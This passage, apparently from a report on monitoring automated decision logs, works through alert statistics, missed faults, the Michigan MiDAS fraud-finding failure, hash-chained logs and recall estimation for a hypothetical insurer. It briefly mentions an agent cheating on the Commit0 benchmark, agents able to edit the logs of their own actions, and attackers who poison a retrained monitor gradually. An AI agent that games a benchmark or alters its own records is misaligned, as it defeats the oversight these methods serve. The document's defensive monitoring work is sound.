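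This is a vendor's account of an unfinished product, and it gives no recall or precision for the whole pipeline. The published scores are for Mambark alone, and the best are on BGL and similar datasets, where much simpler methods also score well. Shortlisting only one event in a million also limits recall. If one event in 100,000 were malicious, the agent would receive at most a tenth of the malicious events. That may be enough in security, where one attack leaves many traces, but each of the insurer's faults might appear in only one record. The costs are also hard to check, because Grislain puts the agent's saving at about four orders of magnitude, but a drop from tens of millions of dollars to tens of dollars would be six.

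### Conformal p-values and false discoveries

An isolation-forest score of 0.74 doesn't tell the insurer how often a sound claim would score that high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way to find out, which works with almost any detector. The insurer sets aside n records that it knows to be sound and that it didn't use to train the detector. These are the calibration records. For each new record it calculates

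p = (1 + number of calibration records that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose there are 9,999 calibration records and only four of them score at least as high as a new claim. The claim's p-value is 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005. A sound claim would have a p-value that low at most 0.05% of the time. The p-value isn't the chance that the claim is sound, which also depends on the base rate.

With a million claims, about 500 sound ones would have p-values of 0.0005 or less. The insurer might therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged records that are sound. A standard method for this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

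1. Sort the p-values of all m records from lowest to highest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, α.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than k × α ÷ m.
4. Flag the first k records.

Suppose the insurer wants to isolate its 100 faults at a false discovery rate of 10%. To flag 100 records, it needs p-values no higher than 100 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00001. But with 9,999 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 10,000, which is ten times too high. Even a detector that scored every fault above every calibration record couldn't meet the limit.

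A calibration set of 9,999 records is too small to separate the faults from the most extreme sound claims. On average, about 100 of the day's sound claims would score above the whole calibration set by chance. They would have the same p-value as the 100 faults, 0.0001, so if the procedure flagged every record with that p-value, about half of the alerts would be false. It would flag nothing, because it would need at least 1,000 records with that p-value and there would be only about 200.

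With 99,999 calibration records, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.00001, and only about ten sound claims would tie with the faults. The limit for 110 records is 0.000011, so the procedure would flag all 110, and about 9% would be false alerts. This still assumes a perfect detector. If only 60 faults scored above all the calibration records, the insurer would need about 150,000 calibration records.

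Reviewers would need 50 working days to confirm that 99,999 records are sound. If the insurer used a random sample without checking it, the sample would contain about ten faults. Their high scores would raise the p-values of new faults, so the procedure would probably flag nothing.

The 10% is also only an average over the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn. On a typical day, two sound claims might score above everything in one set, while 25 might score above everything in another. If the insurer kept using the second set, 20% of its alerts would be false day after day. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers. Neither the original nor the adjusted p-values protect against drift. For example, after a gale, sound storm claims may score higher than anything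 in a calibration set from a calm month.

A false discovery rate of 10% is stricter than the insurer needs for human review. Its reviewers can read 2,000 alerts even if 97% are false, so it can give them the 2,000 highest-scoring alerts. The guarantee is more useful when an alert triggers a disruptive action, such as freezing a payment, before anyone reviews it.

### How many alerts security teams get

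Computer security teams have had too many alerts for decades, but reliable figures are scarce. A widely quoted survey by Vectra, which sells detection software, found that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, can't deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false, according to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026). *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of about 100 a day, with close to 1,000 in the largest organisations, but notes that there is no standard benchmark and that other reports give figures above 10,000. The figures differ partly because organisations vary in size and in how they set their detectors.

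Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded the alerts from one security tool on 44 servers at a software company. Six rules produced 15,060 alerts in a week. A simulated attack caused 1,866 of them, and the other 13,194 were false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, checking the week's false alerts from this one tool would take about 27 people working full time.

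*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites research showing that analysts learn to ignore whole types of alert that harmless local activity usually explains. This is reasonable, but if an attack triggers the same type of alert, analysts will probably ignore that alert too. The problem also occurs in hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, according to studies that the same paper cites.

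AI agents may produce even more alerts. Codenotary, which sells agent monitoring, told Techzine that its software covers more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them, or 210,000. The alerts include repeated retries and excessive text processing as well as leaked passwords, and the article doesn't say how many turned out to be faults. OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents raised about seven moderate alerts a day. The difference is probably due more to what each company counts as an alert than to how the agents behave. At Codenotary's rate, the insurer would get 70,000 alerts a day, which would take its reviewers 35 days to check.

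### Which alerts to review first

Uetz and colleagues tested five simple ways to rank security alerts on eight datasets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one:

| Alerts rank higher if | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| several different rules fire on the same computer within an hour | 0.87 |
| many alerts occur on the same computer within a minute | 0.81 |
| the rule's author rated it as severe | 0.72 |
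| they don't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 |
| their type is rare | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

The combination worked very well on the two datasets where true alerts were rarest, at about 0.5% and 3% of all alerts. Analysts who read only the top 10% of alerts would have found 43 of 44 true alerts in one dataset and 50 of 51 in the other. If the alerts had been ranked by severity instead, they would have found about 29 and 8.

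Rarity did no better than chance on average, but in several of the datasets the attack caused a large share of all the alerts, up to 98%, so attack alerts weren't rare. On the two datasets where they were rare, rarity scored 0.99 and 0.40. It can evidently work very well or fail, depending on the kind of fault.

Most of the datasets come from simulated networks, so the results may overstate how well the method works on real ones. The best version waits about half an hour to see which other alerts arrive. Without that wait, the average AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.75. Still, the method needs no training data, and one ordinary processor core can rank 36 million alerts a day. The insurer could apply it by moving an alert up the list when several detectors flag the same agent run, or when many alerts involve the same garage.

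These rankings put the likeliest faults first, but some faults do far more damage than others. The insurer could instead rank alerts by expected harm, which is the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss if nobody corrects it. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes equally long to check. If that isn't true, expected harm per minute is a better guide:

| Alert | Chance of a fault | Loss | Expected harm | Review time | Harm per minute |
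|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €48,000 paid on a €480 claim | 90% | €47,520 | €42,768 | 2 minutes | €21,384 |
| Customer's file exported and email address changed | 30% | €5,000 | €1,500 | 10 minutes | €150 |
| €310,000 paid for a vintage car | 1% | €310,000 | €3,100 | 60 minutes | €52 |
| €600 bicycle theft claim refused | 20% | €600 | €120 | 5 minutes | €24 |

The vintage car has twice the expected harm of the exported file, but the insurer prevents more harm by checking the file first. The numbers are hard to get. The insurer has to estimate the chances from past reviews, because an anomaly score isn't a probability, and someone has to put a price on each kind of harm. Ranking by money also puts the refused bicycle claim last, even though €600 may matter more to that customer than €47,520 does to the insurer.

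Grouping duplicate alerts reduces the number of reviews without requiring any cost estimates. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* cites a setting in which 64% of alerts were redundant. If the same were true of the insurer's 10,089 alerts, grouping would leave about 3,600 to review. But one decision would then cover a whole group, so a reviewer could miss a fault within it. If a group contains 49 sound claims and one faulty one, and the reviewer opens only one record at random before closing the group, there is a 98% chance of missing the fault.

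Silencing a type of alert saves even more time and does no harm at first, but reviewers will miss real faults when the system changes and the silenced type starts to include them. According to the subtitle of *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of security rules, such exceptions accumulate and persist. The insurer could give each exception an expiry date, but its reviewers would then have to spend time renewing the exceptions.

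Security teams also divide the work by experience. Junior analysts usually sort the alerts and pass the difficult ones to senior colleagues, as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes. If five of the insurer's reviewers spent one minute on each alert, they could sort 2,400 a day, and the other 15 could check 1,500 of those with care. That is only 20% more than the 2,000 that all 20 could check with care, and the junior reviewers would have to dismiss at least 900 alerts after a minute's look. A minute may be enough to catch a misplaced decimal point, but not to judge whether a refusal is discriminatory, which takes expert knowledge, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out about similar decisions at banks.

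Finally, the insurer could automatically hold any decision that triggers an alert until someone checks it. Of these options, only this one prevents harm while the alert waits in the queue, but customers with sound claims have to wait too. Suppose each unnecessary delay costs the insurer €10 in phone calls and complaints. With the isolation forest alone, 9,999 delays would cost about €100,000 a day, or €1,111 for each of the 90 faults stopped. The queue would also grow by about 8,000 claims a day. If the monitor is added as a second stage and the two stages' errors are independent, 100 delays would cost €1,000 a day, or about €12 for each of the 81 faults stopped.

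## Faults that look normal or leave no record

Suppose the insurer's claims model has wrongly denied claims from one district since the model's first day, because a mistake in an address table puts the whole district on a flood plain. The district sends in 200 home claims a day, and the model denies 100 of them. Without the mistake it would deny 40, so this district accounts for 60 of the insurer's 100 daily faults. The denial rate there has always been about 50%, with no jump or slow rise, and each wrong denial has the same reason code as thousands of correct ones.

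An alarm based on that history would go off only when somebody corrected the table. The denial rate would then fall from 50% to 20%, a drop of about 8.5 standard deviations if the claims are independent. Comparing the district with its neighbours would reveal the fault much sooner. But if the same mistake affected every district, no comparison within the log would help.

### Rare and different

Anomaly detection assumes that faults are rare and look different from correct records. How rare a fault is depends on which records the detector compares it with. The wrong denials are 60 records in a million across the whole log, but they are 60 of every 100 denials in the district, so a detector with a separate baseline for each district would treat them as normal. Some faults are common however they are counted, as the attacks were in several of Uetz and colleagues' datasets.

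A fault can also be very rare and still look ordinary. Only the plumber's invoice distinguishes the wrongly refused €900 water claim from a correct refusal, so whether a fault looks unusual depends partly on what the insurer records.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, two network security researchers, explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had worked so much better for tasks like spam filtering than for finding new attacks. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then finds more of the same. A detector of new attacks has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works if the examples cover nearly everything normal, but network traffic is too varied for that. Sommer and Paxson added that mistakes have serious consequences in security, that good test data are scarce, and that operators can't tell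 from an alert what the unusual traffic means. They didn't consider the problem hopeless, and advised researchers to pick a narrow, clearly defined task.

Researchers have since answered some of these objections. A language-model monitor can identify the rule that an action broke, so the operator knows what the alert means, and it can use knowledge from outside the log. Hodoscope helped its developers find the Commit0 exploit without any examples of it, although a person had to recognise the cheating. The objection about variety still seems right, given how often DeepLog raised false alarms on new types of event. Testing hasn't improved much either, since many tests of agent monitors still use sets of traces in which about half are faulty.

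### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had a fault that affected a whole state. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, but anyone checking its decision log would have faced the same problem as with an AI system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked:

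1. MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the pay that employers had reported for the quarter.
2. If an employer hadn't given weekly figures, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks.
3. If the person seemed to have had pay and benefits in the same quarter, MiDAS sent a questionnaire.
4. If no reply arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the person ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information on purpose.
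5. MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could go on to take tax refunds and wages.

Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for four weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks of the quarter. Step 2 spreads the $5,200 evenly over all 13 weeks, at $400 a week, so the person appears to have worked through all nine weeks on benefits.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

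| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The 70% figure, or about 44,000 cases, comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives a higher figure of 93% from an earlier, partial review, in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases. Both percentages measure wrong findings of fraud. The agency says that in most of the cases it reversed in its final review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

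It is hard to tell how many of these decisions a person really made. In connection with a lawsuit, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have come from "auto-adjudication", the plaintiffs' term, but its own review attributed 64% of the cases to the computer program. The two figures probably use different definitions. The case history showed the word "batch" when MiDAS had moved a case forward automatically, and a staff member's name when a person had. But staff could use the same decision trees as MiDAS to decide cases, so a name doesn't show that anyone weighed the evidence.

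How to combine automated and human-validated monitoring is still an open question, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report based on three workshops and 87 papers. In Michigan, 44% of the findings that involved an investigator were wrong, about half the rate for the others. The investigators may have caught some mistakes or received stronger cases. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate, which suggests that adding a person isn't enough if the person relies on the same evidence and rules as the program.

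### The comparison that could have exposed MiDAS

A detector trained on MiDAS's own records would probably have missed the fault, because wrong and correct findings could look the same in the log. The log for a typical wrong finding showed quarterly pay, benefits and no reply.

The most direct test would have been to compare the spread-out pay with weekly payroll records for a sample of the accused. This would have taken staff time and employers' cooperation, but even a few dozen cases would have shown that the formula put earnings in the wrong weeks.

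The agency also had evidence in its existing appeal records. Administrative law judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), and dismissed, reversed, changed or sent back the rest. They upheld 21% of the agency's other appealed decisions. In 2015 the agency's staff took back thousands of cases that were waiting for a judge. By September they had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 8%, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

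People who appeal aren't a random sample, and an appeal that ends in dismissal doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong, so the 92% isn't an error rate for all cases. It was still a good reason to investigate, and the later review of people who hadn't appealed showed that most of the findings against them were wrong too.

Comparing fraud findings before and after the launch would have shown a change, but not whether it was bad. Metro Times reports an immediate spike in fraud cases. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. But a contractor had recommended automation because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, so a manager who expected more fraud findings could have seen the spike as a success.

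### Baselines that already contain the fault

In both the flood-plain example and MiDAS, the fault was there when the baseline began. Even a much smaller share of faults can hide others of the same kind. Suppose sound travel claims average €800 with a standard deviation of €400, and a currency error makes the insurer's system pay €4,000 on some of them. The insurer flags any payment more than three standard deviations above the average:

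| Share of baseline records with the error | Average | Standard deviation | Score of a €4,000 payment | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €800 | €400 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 1% | €832 | €510 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 5% | €960 | €799 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 10% | €1,120 | €1,032 | 2.8 | No |

The faulty payments raise the average a little and the standard deviation a lot, so each one looks less extreme.

The insurer could use the median instead of the average, and measure spread by the typical distance from the median. If 10% of the records had the error and the sound claims followed a normal curve, the median would rise only to about €856, and a €4,000 payment would still score about 6.9. But unusual legitimate claims would also keep their high scores. If one customer in ten travels on business and makes large claims, those claims would trigger alerts indefinitely. The method also fails when most records are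 faulty, as most of the district's denials are.

Reading a random sample of the baseline by hand is a quick way to check for common faults. If 5% of the records are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty record. But the reviewer also has to recognise the fault, and someone who looked up the district in the insurer's own address table would wrongly conclude that the denials were right.

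That reviewer needs a reference from outside the system, such as a public flood map. Outside data cost money and contain errors too. If the map and the table disagreed about 1% of claims only because addresses are spelled differently in each, the insurer would get 10,000 mismatches a day, five times its review capacity. Comparing whole districts would work better, since a district that is on a flood plain in one source and on a hill in the other is a single mismatch to check.

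Many decisions lack ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with a system's output. Rao and colleagues list this as a barrier to monitoring. The right answers may arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available.

### Baselines that move with the fault

Many detectors update their baseline so that they don't keep raising alarms about old changes. If a fault grows slowly enough, the baseline follows it.

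Suppose the insurer compares each day's denial rate with the average of the previous seven days, and an alarm goes off if the difference exceeds 1.5 percentage points. A fault then raises the rate by 0.05 points a day. The seven-day average is centred four days earlier, so on a typical day the gap is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 points. After 200 days the rate has risen from 20% to 30%, and the system denies 100,000 more claims a day than before. With normal daily variation, the alarm might have gone off once or twice in that time, which staff could easily put down to chance.

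The same thing can happen to a next-event model that the insurer retrains every month on the latest traces. If an agent exports customers' files a little more often each month and nobody reviews the alerts, the model may eventually rank an export among its top three predictions. An attacker who knows about the retraining could exploit this by starting with a few harmless exports.

One remedy is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. With the baseline fixed at 20%, the average rise would reach the alarm level in 30 days. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated, so new products, higher repair prices or a different mix of customers will also set off alarms, and someone will have to find the cause each time before resetting the baseline. The insurer could also exclude traces with unreviewed alerts from the next-event model's training data, but then each legitimate new behavior by the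 agent would keep producing alerts until a reviewer approved it.

Sudden legitimate changes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a new version of the claims agent begins every run with a new address-checking tool. The tool wasn't in the next-event model's training data, so the model flags all million traces on the first day. Retraining it on the new version's first week would clear the alerts, but it would also make any fault that was common that week part of the baseline, which could include a fault like the one in the district.

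A safer approach is to test the new version before it takes over. The insurer could run both versions on the same 100,000 past claims, with simulated tools. If the outcomes differed in 2% of claims, its reviewers would need one day to check the 2,000 differences. The insurer would have to pay for the extra runs, give up a day of ordinary reviews and delay the release. The test also wouldn't find mistakes that both versions make. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and an insurer that rents its model may not be able to spare a day of reviews for each release.

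### What appeals and complaints can add

Customers know facts that the log doesn't contain, such as whether they live on a hill. Suppose 5% of wrongly denied customers appeal, and 1% of correctly denied customers do. In a 30-day month, the district would then produce about 102 appeals, compared with 12 from a similar district without the mistake. That difference is easy to notice if someone counts appeals by district. Successful appeals are even stronger evidence, because someone has checked the facts again.

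This evidence arrives late, after customers have gone without their money, and handling appeals takes skilled staff. In Michigan, the number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17. Appeals are also less likely to reveal overpayments than underpayments, because a customer who receives €48,000 on a €480 claim is much less likely to write in than one who receives nothing.

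A small number of appeals doesn't prove that decisions are sound. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, people may not report problems if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. In Michigan, judges or other parts of the appeals process resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while 62,784 went unappealed. MiDAS posted many of its notices to online accounts, including those of people who had stopped claiming years earlier, and some people learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. The faulty notices therefore caused wrong findings and reduced the appeals that could have revealed them.

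### Events that never reached the log

Much of the mail the Michigan agency sent came back as undeliverable, but the agency didn't mark the addresses as out of date in MiDAS. People who ignored the questionnaire and people who never received it therefore had the same entry, "no reply", and no detector could have told them apart using that entry. The remedy was to record returned letters and unopened messages, and to stop treating a missing reply as an answer. The agency later reviewed its findings and overturned all those based on a failure to reply.

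Information missing from an AI agent's log is often in another system's log. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring, because the parts of an AI system may run on many machines that each keep separate records. According to work they cite on groups of agents, communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

At the insurer, an agent might send one instruction to pay €990. The payment service gets no confirmation from the bank, tries again and pays twice. The agent's trace contains one ordinary payment and the result "success", while the second payment appears only in the payment service's log. To find the duplicate, the insurer has to attach the same claim number to both records and compare the totals every day. This takes engineering work and cooperation from suppliers, and produces some false mismatches, for example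 when one system records a payment just before midnight and the other just after.

A daily comparison with an independent record can also reveal missing traces. If the bank made 800,000 payments and the log contains only 799,940 payment decisions, 60 payments need an explanation. But there may be no independent record if an agent uses a new tool that only reads files and that nobody has connected to the logging software. The insurer could block all tools that don't pass through a logged gateway, though this would make new tools slower to introduce. Even that wouldn't cover an employee who pastes a claim into a chatbot on a personal account, a gap that participants in NIST's workshops also raised.

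### Gaps that the organisation creates itself

Some organisations keep only a sample of their logs to save money. They are more likely to keep every step of a pattern if they sample whole traces rather than individual steps. Suppose the insurer keeps 10% of its agents' steps, chosen independently. The chance that it keeps both the export of a customer's file and the change of email address is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For a pattern of three steps, the chance is 0.1%. If the insurer instead keeps every step of 10% of the traces, the chance is 10% however long the pattern is, and storage costs about the same.

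The insurer could also wait until a run has finished and keep only traces with an error or an alert. This saves the most storage, but it discards every fault that looked normal, along with the fault-free traces the insurer would need for a new baseline. The insurer should at least keep a random sample of the other traces.

Privacy rules create other gaps. If the insurer removes addresses from its log to protect customers, it might not be able to tell whether it treats one district worse than another. Removing only names may not protect people much. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can help someone identify a user. A compromise is to keep a district code in the log and the full address in a separate file that few people can open. Reviews that need the address would take longer, and in a very small district the code might still identify a customer.

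### Altered records and hash chains

A log can also be wrong because somebody changed it. An employee might want to hide a mistake, or an agent might have permission to edit the files that record its own actions. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

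h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the code for record i. With invented codes, much shorter than real ones, the start of a chain might look like this:

| Record | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse €900 water claim | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | Pay €2,600 | 7f3a | c21e |
| 3 | Pay €220 | c21e | 08b5 |

If someone changes €2,600 to €1,600, record 2 no longer produces c21e, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 also breaks the chain.

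However, a person who controls the whole log can change record 2 and quickly recalculate every later code. They can also cut records off the end, leaving a shorter chain that is still consistent. The insurer therefore has to regularly give the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. The auditor can later confirm that the records up to that code have the same content and order as when the insurer sent it. If the insurer sends a code every hour, someone could still change a record unnoticed for up to an hour after the event, until the next code is sent.

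A hash chain can't prove that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything that happened. It would have preserved MiDAS's "no reply" entries, including those for people who never got the letter. A hash chain also doesn't restore the original text after a change, so the insurer needs a separate backup.

Hash chains can also conflict with privacy, because deleting a customer's record makes it impossible to recalculate its hash. The insurer can avoid this by storing the personal details in a separate file and putting only a hash of them in the chain. It should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, because otherwise someone could try every address in the district until one produced the right hash. After the insurer deletes the details and the random number, the chain can still be verified, but a reviewer can no longer check whether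 that customer's claim was decided correctly.

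## Estimating how many faults are missed

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check all 2,000 of a day's alerts and confirm 60 faults. They can then calculate the detector's precision, which is 3%, but not its recall, which also depends on how many faults are in the 998,000 records nobody opened. If those records contain 40 faults, recall is 60%. If they contain 3,000, recall is 2%, and the reviewers can't tell from the alerts alone which is the case.

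Medical researchers have the same problem with software that picks out patients from health records. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulates studies in which reviewers check every patient the software flags but only some of the others. Ignoring that difference still gave correct estimates of precision, but it substantially biased estimates of the other measures of accuracy.

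Retraining the detector on reviewed alerts can make it miss more of the faults it already tends to miss. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 100 daily faults are wrong amounts and 50 are misread policies, and the detector flags 48 wrong amounts but only 12 misread policies. The faults labelled in the new training data then include four wrong amounts for every misread policy. The other 38 misread policies are left out or, if the insurer labels every unflagged record as sound, included as examples of correct decisions. The retrained detector might flag all 50 wrong amounts and only 10 misread policies. Precision would still be 3%, so it would not reveal the problem, and the next round of training data would have even fewer misread policies labelled as faults. Adding faults that the insurer found in other ways, such as by random audit, would help to prevent this.

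### Auditing unflagged records

The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the unflagged records. Suppose the insurer's reviewers read a sample of 1,000 and find no faults.

The approximation for planning a random sample, n = 3 ÷ p, also works in reverse. If n records contain no faults, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty records is 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication. For 1,000 records the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 missed faults a day. With 40 missed faults among 998,000 records, a random 1,000 would contain none of them on 96 days out of 100, so the insurer should expect a clean audit.

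*Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that ordinary bootstrap and Student intervals, which estimate uncertainty from the variation within a sample, shrink to zero width when the sample contains no events. The resulting "0% ± 0%" would be misleading. The exact formula for a two-sided 95% interval, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), gives an upper limit of 0.37%, slightly above the limit from the rule of three because that rule is one-sided.

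The bound rises further if reviewers overlook faults. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many clean agent transcripts it takes to rule out flaws in more than 5% of them. The rule of three gives 60 if graders are perfect. They estimated about 75 for people who recognise 80% of flaws and about 120 for software that recognises half. If the insurer's reviewers recognise 70% of faults, the system could be missing up to about 4,300 faults a day despite a clean audit, instead of 3,000.

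The insurer also shouldn't calculate recall every day and average the results. On the 96 days when the audit finds nothing, estimated recall is 100%. On a day when it finds one fault, that fault represents an estimated 998 missed faults, so estimated recall is 60 ÷ (60 + 998), or 6%. The average is about 96%, although true recall is 60%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warns of this bias when samples are small and the records of interest are very rare. Combining the audit results from several months before calculating recall largely avoids it.

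Audits are much easier when faults are common. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food and drink ordering agent using computer-generated conversations. The automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Part of the reason, which a recall figure alone wouldn't have revealed, was that the gate didn't use a language-model judge's notes. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

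### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed faults often score just below the threshold, so the insurer can learn more by auditing records in that range at a higher rate. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 added 8,089 alerts and caught 30 more faults. The 989,911 records that remained unflagged contained only ten faults.

A sample that favours one band of scores needs weights to correct for this:

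missed faults = sum over bands of (records in the band × faults found ÷ records audited)

Suppose the ten extra reviewers audit 150 records a day from the upper band and 850 from the lower one. After 100 days they have found 56 faults in 15,000 upper records and one fault in 85,000 lower records. The estimate is 8,089 × 56 ÷ 15,000 = 30 a day in the upper band, plus 989,911 × 1 ÷ 85,000 = 12 in the lower, or 42 in total. Without weighting the bands by size, the estimate would be 569 a day, based on 57 faults in 100,000 records.

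How much this helps depends on how the insurer divides the sample:

| Daily sample from scores of 0.6 to 0.7 | Daily sample from scores below 0.6 | Standard error of the estimate after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (same rate everywhere) | 992 | 20 faults a day |
| 150 | 850 | 12 faults a day |
| 800 | 200 | 22 faults a day |

Moderate weighting improves the estimate as much as auditing three times as many records would. Heavy weighting makes it worse, because each fault found in the lower band represents thousands of others. Even the moderate design bases its lower-band estimate on a single fault. An interval that allows for this runs from about 28 to 96 missed faults a day, which puts recall between 38% and 68%.

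Pinterest uses similar weighting to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that using risk scores to choose the sample made the share of violations in it 6 to 11 times as high. In the paper's simulation, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made it far wider.

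Pinterest has a language model label the samples, and Dobi and colleagues warn that the model's false positives distort the count most when violations are rare. If such a model wrongly flagged 0.1% of fault-free records, the insurer's 998,000 unflagged records would produce about 998 false detections, compared with 40 real faults. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, deals with this by having people check the model's detections in a sample of the screened-out reports before scaling up the count. The insurer could do the same and audit many more records, but it would still miss any faults the model missed.

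Recall estimates from real agent transcripts can be uncertain. Mohl and colleagues reviewed both flagged and unflagged transcripts, weighted the results, and estimated that one scanner for broken tools had a recall of 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. They had wanted about 100 confirmed flaws, enough for a margin of around 8.5 points, but couldn't find that many. At the insurer's base rate, finding 100 faults would require reading a million randomly chosen records.

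### Planted faults

The insurer can avoid this search by creating faults itself. It could copy 100 sound claims, introduce an error into each, add them to the records that the detector reads, and count how many the detector flags. It must mark the copies so that they aren't paid. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates test cases for language-model judges this way, for example by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist or changing the values an agent passes to a tool.

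Such a test measures recall for the planted kinds of fault. Suppose the insurer plants 90 wrong amounts, which are easy to invent, and 10 misread policies. The detector catches 96% of wrong amounts and 24% of misread policies, so it finds about 89 of the 100 planted faults. If real faults are split evenly between the two kinds, its recall on them is 60%.

Reweighting the results by the real mix of faults would correct this, but the insurer knows the mix only among the 60 faults it has confirmed. Of those, 48 are wrong amounts. Using that mix gives an estimate of 82%, which is still much too high because the kinds of fault the detector tends to miss are underrepresented among the confirmed ones.

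Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones of the same kind, and the insurer can't plant a kind that nobody has thought of. Mohl and colleagues used artificial flaws to develop their scanners but left those flaws out of all their performance figures. The insurer could still benefit from repeating the same test with planted faults after every update. If recall on planted wrong amounts fell from 96% to 70%, something would have broken, whatever the recall on real faults.

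### What two detectors find in common

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in software.

Suppose reviewers confirm 60 faults among one detector's alerts and 50 among another's, with 30 in common. The second detector found half of the first detector's faults. If it also found half of all faults, its 50 imply a total of 100:

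total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the detectors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different faults, so about 20 escaped both.

The calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, or at least that the faults one detector finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. This assumption fails when both detectors are better at finding the same kinds of fault. Suppose the second detector catches 40 of the 50 wrong amounts and 10 of the 50 misread policies. Even if the two detectors' catches are independent within each kind, they will have about 38 wrong amounts and two misread policies in common. The estimate is then 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75, although there are 100 faults. Estimating each kind separately gives 51 wrong amounts and 60 misread policies, which is closer, but the estimate for misread policies is based on only two shared faults.

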